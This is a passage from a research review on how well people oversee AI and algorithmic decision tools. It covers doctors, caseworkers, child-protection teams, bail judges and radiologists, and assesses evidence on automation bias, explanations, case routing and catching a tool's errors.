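*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether 70 American doctors did better consulting an AI before or after diagnosing written cases themselves. Those who diagnosed first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did about 9 points better. They took an average of 10.5 minutes per case, compared with 11.5 for the others, a difference that could also be chance. The AI scored 87% alone, so the trial mainly tested whether doctors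 would accept good advice and is weak evidence about whether they would catch bad advice.

Deciding first can make people hold on to their own wrong answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's triage recommendation when it matched their own judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small exploratory analysis in which 27 people solved puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the answers differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Switching more often when less confident helps only if people are more confident when they are right.

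In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people correct AI-written answers to questions about a company's staff policies, with the source document available. This is the closest test to checking a summary. Participants first read the document, highlighted text or wrote their own answer. These steps improved the finished answers overall but did not significantly offset the harm from facts the AI had invented. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A caseworker who did this would leave both the right and the wrong year of an arrest in the file.

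### Explanations

A reviewer might be able to spot faulty reasons if a tool shows the reasons for its answer. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with short biographies. Online participants decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with help from an AI whose mistakes followed gender stereotypes. Three groups received the same recommendations with different explanations. The first saw the AI's most influential words highlighted, which were gendered, the second saw highlighted words about the job, and the third saw no explanation.

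Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw gendered words suspected bias and overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, but their overrides were no more accurate. They labeled more women as professors, whether or not this was right, which narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. Participants who saw words about the job did the opposite and widened the gap. Both groups received recommendations with the same biased mistakes, but the explanation gave the second group no reason to suspect bias. An auditor who looked only at the gap might conclude that the first group had found the tool's errors, although they had mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

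Trained people have trouble with explanations too. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict, and 75% of the time if they also saw written reasons. For the online participants, the figures were 76% and 80%. Across the experiment, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance on the AI and did not significantly improve accuracy. They also raised the time per judgement from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 12. The tutors followed wrong advice less often than the online participants did, but they also rejected more correct advice and were less accurate overall.

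*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and notes that explanations can make people more confident without improving their decisions. When decisions improve, people may simply be following a good AI more often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, without evaluating its content.

*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether an explanation is worth their attention, so over-reliance is more a response to effort than a fixed weakness of human thinking. For example, a caseworker can quickly check a date if the tool shows her the transcript line it came from. But a supervisor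 who sees a list of factors that raised a child's risk score still can't tell whether the score is right.

A tool could warn that a recommendation may be biased instead of explaining it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 members of the public, who made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of its supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than with the advice by itself. Because the researchers had balanced the advice and generated the bias figures at random, the experiment doesn't show whether an accurate warning would help people correct a biased tool.

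Changing how the tool words its advice may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. Their choices were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their choices stayed unbiased. This is one of the better results for a simple change, and the participants included professionals. But participants were unbiased without the AI, so ignoring it was the right response. If staff are biased and the tool is fair, a flag with little influence would leave their bias in place.

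### Links from a summary to its source

A summary could link each statement to the passage that supports it. The caseworker in the invented asylum case would click on the year of the arrest and find the woman's correction on page 41. Checking 30 statements at 20 seconds each would take ten minutes, far less than rereading 58 pages. This meets the condition under which explanations seem to help.

None of these experiments compared summaries with and without such links, so the case for the links rests on that reasoning. The links should be most helpful for catching invented facts and wrong details, but not omissions such as the missing three weeks in custody. To reveal omissions, the tool could mark every passage of the transcript that the summary doesn't use, but in a 58-page interview that would be nearly the whole transcript.

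The tool usually creates both the summary and the links, so it can link a false statement to a passage that looks relevant. Staff might also trust a summary more because it has many links, without opening any of them. An organisation could log how often staff open the links, though a click doesn't show that anyone read the passage.

### Choosing which cases people see

In all the practices so far, a person looks at every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) work out which cases people should decide and which a tool should decide alone. Their method needs a *calibrated* tool, meaning that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true are true.

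Let *x* be the tool's probability that a statement is true. Following the tool gives the right answer with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, so it is right nine times in ten when the rating is 90% or 10%. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the rating *x*. The tool should decide alone whenever

$$V(x) < \max\{x, 1-x\}$$

and a person should decide otherwise. Whether that person should see the rating depends on the shape of *V*. If it curves upwards, showing the exact rating is at least as good as hiding or blurring it. If people slacken badly when they see a confident rating, *V* can bend the other way, and it may be better to withhold some ratings.

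The researchers estimate *V* by showing people every rating, then use it to predict how other arrangements would perform. These predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Accuracy might also depend on how the tool words the rating, or on whether the cases left for people are unusually hard.

In the first experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia. They could search the web, and the researchers paid them 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance to win $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the ratings without internet access. People got 73.5% right and would have got 73.3% by copying the AI, but people and the AI did well on different statements. At a rating of 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, people were right 62% of the time. When the rating was below 33% or above 69%, they would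 have got more right by following it.

By these estimates, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the rest, a little under half, to people along with the rating. The researchers then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact rating | 72.3% |
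| People decide everything and see one of three broad ratings | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its rating | 74.9% |

The chosen policy, in the last row, was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing up the cases. Showing people the rating on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

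People did worse than the AI on its confident cases because they *under-responded*, meaning that they didn't move far enough towards its rating. This was mainly because they overrated what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting the neglect of the AI's rating would add only 0.1. They cite an earlier study in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement, so the explanation may differ for professionals.

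In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that people tend both to over-rely on AI and to under-rely on it, so under-response doesn't contradict the evidence of automation bias.

People also put in less effort when the rating was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. Showing them the ratings reduced their searching and use of outside sources by about a tenth. This had little effect on overall accuracy. The harm was mainly on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the quality of people's own information fell.

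GPT-4o is now an old model, so in August 2026 the researchers repeated the calculation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, it got 86.4% right on its own. They predict that people who judged every statement with the help of its ratings would get 83.0% right, more than three points below the model alone. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%. These predictions combine the new model's ratings with the behaviour of the 2024 participants, who might treat a better model differently.

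All the participants were members of the public checking facts that anyone can look up. A caseworker who has interviewed the applicant may have information that the tool lacks, which would raise *V* and justify sending her more cases. Both kinds of mistake also count equally in the results, although the method allows for other goals. An agency that cares more about wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals would need to set a different threshold.

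### When the tool is confidently wrong about one group

Suppose an agency routes 1,000 benefit claims this way. The tool decides 800 of them alone, each with 95% confidence, and staff decide the other 200. The tool gets 40 of its 800 claims wrong, which is the 5% error rate expected if its confidence is calibrated.

| Claims the tool decides | Number | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with regular wages | 740 | 22 | 97% |
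| Claimants with irregular earnings | 60 | 18 | 70% |
| All | 800 | 40 | 95% |

If staff would get 85% of either group's claims right, they should decide the 60 claims with irregular earnings, because they would make about 9 mistakes where the tool makes 18. But under the routing rule, those claims stay with the tool because its overall accuracy is 95%. Staff never see the 18 errors, however carefully they work on the 200 uncertain claims. If the agency checked 50 automated claims at random, it could expect to see about four from this group and only one of the group's errors.

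With Agarwal and colleagues' method, the agency could estimate accuracy separately for each group and route claims accordingly. It would have to know which groups to look for and have enough claims from each with reliable answers. Separate estimates wouldn't help if the tool predicted the wrong outcome and the agency checked it against that same outcome. The hospital tool, for example, predicted cost instead of illness.

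### Planted errors

A manager can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors in the reviewer's ordinary work. If the reviewer corrects 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. If ten similar reviewers each receive 50 planted errors, the margin of error for the team's catch rate is about 4 percentage points at the same confidence level.

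The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, workers caught far more misspelt figures than errors that depended on the rules, so a manager who planted only misspellings would greatly overestimate how many of the tool's errors reviewers catch. To learn whether reviewers miss more errors about some groups of applicants, the manager would need to plant the same errors in each group's files. Each planted error also takes up review time, and someone must make sure that none affects a real decision.

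Researchers plant errors in many experiments on checking, which shows that the method can measure how often reviewers catch them. None compared a workplace that plants errors with one that doesn't, so they can't show whether the practice makes staff more careful. Telling reviewers what they missed may not help, since Caruso and colleagues found that people's tendency to miss rare targets was stronger when they received feedback.

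### Second readers and second models

If two people each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss an error only 16% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Together they catch 84%. But misses are seldom independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose neither reader can recognise a fifth of the errors, and each catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch

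$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.25^2) = 75\%$$

A third and a fourth reader could not raise this above 80%. If either reader can change the output, wrong overrides increase too. If two readers each wrongly change 2% of correct files, together they will wrongly change almost 4%, unless they have to agree on changes or a third person settles disagreements. Two readers also take about twice the staff time of one.

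The second reader should work from the source without knowing the first reader's decision. Radiologists often read breast scans in pairs, and child-protection teams discuss referrals together, though discussion can make people's mistakes more similar.

A second AI model costs less than a second person, but it may share the first model's faults. The three résumé-ranking models that Wilson and Caliskan tested had a common origin and all favored White men over Black men, so an employer who used one to check another would probably have detected little of this bias. A model from a different developer might help, but the two developers may have trained their models on much of the same text.

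A checking model can also be biased by the answer it is checking. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was told to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer had influenced its analysis. The organisation can avoid this by giving the model only the source until it has produced its own answer. In Lijo's test, AI reviewers missed more errors when their instructions understated the error rate, which suggests that planting errors is as necessary with a checking model as with a person. None of these experiments tested a second human reader or compared a checking model with a human one on the same files.

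### Training and accountability

The simplest form of training is a warning. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, described a biased AI's error rate to people in two ways, stressing either how often it was right or how often it was wrong. Stressing the errors did more to protect people from the bias. The medical samples and diseases were invented, so nobody had relevant expertise. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, a warning about discrimination did not stop the biased tool from influencing the decisions of European recruiters and bankers.

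Longer training has weaker support. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are trained to use it. But getting more out of a good tool is a different skill from catching a faulty one. Chen and colleagues' experiment with tutors also shows that training in the subject can make people reject good advice. The association test that some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took before choosing job candidates isn't yet proven as training either.

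None of the participants in these experiments had to answer for their decisions to a manager or to the person the file was about. Payment is a poor substitute, since Beck and colleagues' bonus made no clear difference, and Agarwal and colleagues' participants still underused the AI even though they earned money for every right answer.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests that blaming staff only for overrides that go wrong will make them follow the tool too often. An employer could instead require staff to write down their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the tool, at least in a random sample of cases. Disagreeing would then no longer mean extra work, but writing the reasons would take time, and staff could soon start pasting the same sentence into every file.

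## Field trials and natural experiments with professionals

Unlike the participants in the experiments so far, child-protection workers, judges and radiologists can do serious harm by getting a case wrong. Researchers have studied all three groups using ranking tools in their ordinary work, either through randomised trials or through *natural experiments*, in which an accident or a policy change determined which cases came with a score or recommendation. Nobody knows the right answer to a real case in advance, so the researchers judged decisions by what happened afterwards, such as an injury, an arrest or a cancer diagnosis.

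### A risk score for child-protection teams

The trial in *Better Together* ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review new reports of abuse and neglect. Each team had about five social workers, including a supervisor, and all of them had to agree on what to do. The teams sent an investigator to about 30% of the families.

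When a household first came up, the researchers randomly assigned it to have a risk score available or not, and it kept that status if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. After a team had heard the allegation, one member could look up the score. Like Allegheny County's, it ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%. The score summarised the family's history with child-protection services, nearly all of which staff could look up themselves, and took no account of the new allegation. Consulting it was optional, and the teams' notes show that they did so in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

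The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. The county achieved this without carrying out more investigations.

That 21% fall is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. An index that averages six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the way of combining them. All six did fall, though, and the drop was largest at the worst end of the index. About 1.5% of the children without a score were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of those with one. A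 temporary outage also provided an accidental check. It kept the team from seeing the scores of 11% of the children who should have had one, and these children did about as well as those in the control group.

The number of investigations stayed the same, so the teams must have chosen different families. At each score, the investigation rate was nearly the same with the tool as without it, but the teams picked different children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score and on 6% when it had not, although the investigators did not normally see the score. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer later hospital visits when the team had seen a score, but that result is borderline.

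The researchers think the score saved the teams from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. With the score, the notes mentioned siblings or custody about 7% more often and used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", about 6.5% more often. Almost all the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those where the team had written that something was unclear or had talked for at least 15 minutes. This explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on word counts in notes of very uneven quality. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores. This also suggests that staff use scores selectively rather than apply them as a rule.

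The results on disparities are weaker. Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had worse hospital outcomes than other children, and Black children probably did too. The score appeared to narrow these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their data.

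They also found that, without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar one. With the score, the rates were about the same. If that is right, the tool prevented a large number of unnecessary investigations of Black families. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so chance probably explains part of the gap.

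### Estimating what the score would have done alone

The trial did not directly test whether the county could have done even better by deciding cases by the score alone. State law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, so the researchers couldn't include a group handled that way and had to estimate its results.

They took the control group, ranked the children by score, and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. Where the team and the ranking agreed about a child, they used the child's actual outcome. If only the team had chosen to investigate, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. If only the ranking would have chosen the child, they had to guess how much a visit would have helped. They gave each of these children the outcome

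$$\max(y - R,\ H_{\min})$$

where *y* is the harm the child actually suffered, *R* is the assumed benefit of a visit and $H_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value of the index, for a child with no relevant hospital visits. They then repeated the calculation for a range of values of *R*.

Teams with the score did slightly better than this favourable version of the algorithm as long as *R* was below one standard deviation. That limit is generous, since children whom the county placed in foster care differed from the rest by only about half a standard deviation. But the teams' advantage could be due to chance. The trial gives no sign that automation would have been better, but it does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation.

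The estimate of who would be investigated needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't depend on what a visit achieves. Using the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers' own decisions did.

The researchers also considered a softer rule that would force an investigation when a child scores very high. Among children who scored 20 and whom the team did not investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score, but only 0.1 above when it had one. A compulsory investigation might well have helped the first group, but teams that had the score seem to have already found most of the children who needed one.

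### Three more counties' experience with scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual records. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

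Staff in Northampton therefore acted on high scores much more directly than the Colorado teams did. Both trials found that access to a score helped, but they measured the benefit differently. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital records because they depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to call. Allegheny County's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that the county stopped predicting repeat referrals because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. In the Colorado trial, the score had no detectable effect on later referrals even though hospital visits fell.

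Foster-care placement is also an awkward outcome to predict, because a tool that predicts placements and also leads to more of them creates a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* describes a trial run of a hotline tool that predicts placement. The screeners who first read a report didn't see its score. A supervisor had to approve every decision not to investigate and ran each of those files through the tool, but didn't have to read the file if the score was between 1 and 8. The score therefore determined which decisions got a second look, and if a screener wrongly closed a case that the tool also scored low, nobody would catch the mistake. A trial in which people read every record and also get a score doesn't test whether it is safe to leave some records unread.

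*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found much smaller effects in a large county in the western United States. Because of a software limitation, screening teams there could see a score in their morning sessions but not in the afternoon. The researchers compared the two using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and gave more of the others a gentler response, which the county calls an assessment. Nothing changed for higher-risk families, and the small effects faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so this finding doesn't come from a sceptic of such tools. The benefits in the Colorado trial lasted throughout the three-quarters of the trial that had enough follow-up to measure them, but that was only about a year.

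### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

These trials don't measure whether staff catch a tool's mistakes. Suppose a team working alone would misjudge 30 of every 100 referrals and a tool would misjudge 20. If the team copied all of the tool's judgments, the team would make a third fewer mistakes, and a trial would correctly report that the tool had helped, even though the team had caught none of the tool's mistakes.

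To measure the catch rate, researchers need cases in which they know the tool was wrong. An ethics board probably wouldn't let them show false risk scores to people handling real reports of child abuse, but a software fault caused Allegheny County's screening tool to do this. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss parts of a family's long history of contact with the county. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* later recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown.

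A 2022 follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reports that in 10,946 referrals up to December 2017, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most errors were small, and only about one score in ten was off by more than five points.

Staff did not just follow the displayed score. If they had, they would have investigated referrals with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. But among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The county then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

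The fault also hid warning labels on many referrals. A referral was supposed to be labeled "mandatory screen-in" if a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had this label, 1,958 appeared without it. Staff investigated those referrals about as often as the ones with the label.

They could do this because they had information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the records the tool was supposed to use, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. The team in the invented case of the nine-year-old had no such records to check.

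It is less clear that staff recognized the errors as errors. A screener who read the file, thought the family was in trouble and sent an investigator would have corrected a low score even if she had barely looked at the score. Screeners probably did pay some attention to the scores, because their decisions changed when the tool arrived. Investigations rose from 65% to 77% of the referrals that should have carried the label and fell from 61% to 49% of the others. But correcting scores doesn't seem to have led staff to the fault behind them. The first paper suggests that staff might have found it if the screen had shown the figures behind each score, but also that they might have trusted those figures and stopped opening the records.

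Staff did less well with false alarms, the 41 referrals where the label appeared by mistake. They seemed more likely to investigate these than similar referrals without a label, and the investigations less often led to services. With so few cases, this is only a hint of automation bias, according to the follow-up, but it is what McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame would predict. Staff could open an unlabelled case without permission, but to close a labelled one they had to go to a supervisor and disagree with a warning.

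The main weakness of this evidence is that the fault didn't affect families at random. A false zero erased more for families with more history, so their scores were more likely to be too low. The follow-up adjusts for this by comparing referrals with the same correct score, kind of allegation, month and screener. Even then, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. If staff had only corrected for the fault, the odds would have been equal, so the affected families must have been more worrying in ways that even the correct score didn't reflect. The fault therefore provides good evidence that staff didn't passively accept low scores, but not a reliable estimate of how often they caught wrong ones. "Correct" here also means only the score the tool should have displayed, which can still be wrong about a child.

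### Race and poverty in Allegheny County

The follow-up also compared how often the county investigated different groups before it had the tool, how often it did so with the tool, and an estimate of how often it would have done so by following the displayed scores alone.

| Referrals | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
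| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood with at least 20% of households in poverty | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

Staff investigated referrals involving Black children 9 percentage points more often than other referrals, both before and after they had the tool. Following the score alone would have widened that gap to 15 points. The gap by neighbourhood was 1 point when staff used the tool and would have been 11 points if they had followed the score alone. The score-alone estimates use the faulty scores shown to staff, so they don't show what would have happened with a properly working tool.

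The follow-up attributes the smaller racial gap to everything staff considered besides the score, rather than to overriding the tool more often for one group. It found that they responded to changes in the score in much the same way whatever the child's race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), which draws on interviews and observations at the same county, describes a worker who looked through parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Most workers told the researchers that reducing disparities was an unintended effect of looking at the whole situation.

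Other research on the county is more favourable to the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that it reduced the gaps between Black and White children in both screening and removals. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports an estimated 73% fall in the removal gap among investigated referrals, from 4.3% to 1.2%. The follow-up to the faulty-score study found no such change in screening, possibly because it covered only the first 17 months, when many of the scores were wrong. None of these findings suggests that staff with the score treated Black families worse than staff without it.

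### Judges who override a risk score

Human judgement looks much worse in results from American courts. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where a tool predicts *misconduct* (missing court or being arrested again) and recommends release or detention. Judges often overrode both kinds of recommendation.

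To see whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a lenient judge would otherwise look bad simply for releasing more people. The comparison is also fair to defendants. If both release the same number of people and fewer of those released by the tool misbehave, the tool must also be detaining fewer people who would have caused no trouble.

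A detained defendant cannot miss court, so nobody can observe what some of the people the tool would have released would have done. The researchers got around this problem by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which means that all the judges see similar defendants.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the tool would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Some judges release 80% of this low-scoring group, and 10% of those they release misbehave. Other judges release 90% of the group, and 11% of those misbehave. If the trend continues, we would expect about 12% to misbehave when a judge releases the whole group, as the tool would. Suppose another judge also releases 80% of all her defendants but chooses some of them differently. If 14% of those she releases misbehave, her overrides have raised the misbehavior rate by 2 percentage points.

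On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool, while the rest did better on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random. These estimates assume that the trend continues in a roughly straight line, but the researchers got similar results when they extended it in several other ways and when they defined misconduct differently.

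The better judges would be hard to pick out in advance. Their demographics, politics and experience were similar to the others', though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A log of overrides wouldn't identify them either, since both groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

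Employers may face the same problem. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode the guidance of an algorithm or test made worse hires.

### The effect of adding a recommendation

Judges usually receive a score for a defendant's risk together with a recommendation about what to do, which makes it hard to know which one changes their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case where the recommendation was introduced separately. Judges in Kentucky could already see each defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require a cash payment from defendants at low or moderate risk. The way the tool calculated risk did not change.

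Lenient decisions for those defendants rose by about 50%. Some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the new policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. With the remaining cases accounted for, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

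Another comparison avoids most of this problem because it covers defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. A judge hardly needed a tool to see that they were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for them. Albright attributes the rise to judges being able to share the blame if they follow a recommendation and something goes wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess's model uses the same mechanism, and the Kentucky figures suggest that its effect is large. However, the figures don't measure blame directly, and judges may also have followed the recommendation because they took it as the state's official policy.

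Kentucky's strong recommendation pushed judges towards leniency for people at lower risk, but the figures here don't measure whether judges' decisions improved. A natural experiment in Maryland comes closer to a test of faulty advice, because people there sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when working out the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research which found that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. The Allegheny screeners did roughly the reverse, correcting low scores more reliably than false alarms. People in the two settings had different things to fear, so it would be unwise to assume that reviewers everywhere lean towards caution or towards leniency.

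### One radiologist or two

The largest trial of a tool that decides how much human attention a case gets was in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or a system in which AI first scored the images for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read the lower-scoring images and two read the highest-scoring ones. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

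The AI-supported system found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and had no more false alarms. In interim results, it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance.

Interval cancers show what screening missed. Counting both the cancers found at screening and those found in the interval afterwards, screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% under the usual system. So for every 100 interval cancers under the usual system, screening had found about 282. With AI, there were about 88 interval cancers and screening had found about 363. The AI-supported system therefore found about 81 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 12 from turning up in the interval. Many of the others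 would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may well help. Some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The results show that the second reader was not needed for every image, but the rise in the detection rate overstates the gain that patients would notice.

Images with low scores in this system got less checking, but a radiologist looked at every one, so a cancer that the AI had scored too low could still be found. In child protection, however, a low score can contribute to a decision not to visit at all. The Swedish arrangement is hard to copy there because a home visit takes much longer than reading an X-ray. But a county could copy part of it by having one person read every low-scoring file in full and a team discuss the high-scoring ones, which is nearly the opposite of Northampton's trial run.

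The trial compared whole systems, so it can't separate the AI's contribution from the radiologists'. To measure how often the radiologists caught the AI's misses, the researchers would have to count the cancers that the AI scored low but the single reader found. If the single reader became less vigilant, the totals might not show it, as long as the AI found enough extra cancers to compensate.

### Why staff helped in some settings and not in others

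The court and child-protection studies reached opposite results partly because the researchers evaluated the professionals differently. The bail tool predicted misconduct, and the researchers also evaluated judges on misconduct, because the law requires judges to consider little else. The Colorado score predicted removal from home, but the researchers evaluated the teams on children's later hospital visits. The teams could also consider whether visiting a family would help. Many of the highest-scoring children already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. People have more room to improve on a tool when it predicts something other than the outcome the organisation wants.

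The clearest advantage staff had was information the tool lacked. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the correct records, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the designers had left out of the score. The Colorado researchers suggest that leaving it out may have helped, because staff knew exactly what the score covered and what they still had to judge for themselves. The bail judges also had extra information, but most of them used it so badly that they would have done better without it.

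Decision time doesn't explain the difference very well. Bail judges typically decide in minutes, but so did the Colorado teams, who finished about three-quarters of their discussions in under 15 minutes. The Allegheny screeners had time to open the records behind a score, which was probably essential to correcting it. Reviewers may need only enough time for the particular check, which can be short if the evidence is one click away.

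Teamwork is a more promising explanation. A bail judge decides alone, whereas five people in the Colorado trial had to agree, and one could object if another relied too heavily on the score. Some of the gains in fairness there were greater in larger teams. But the county didn't assign people to teams at random, and the benefit to children's health was not detectably greater in larger ones. Haim and Vaithianathan's county also used teams, of up to four people, and the effects there were small, so group discussion doesn't guarantee that a score will make much difference.

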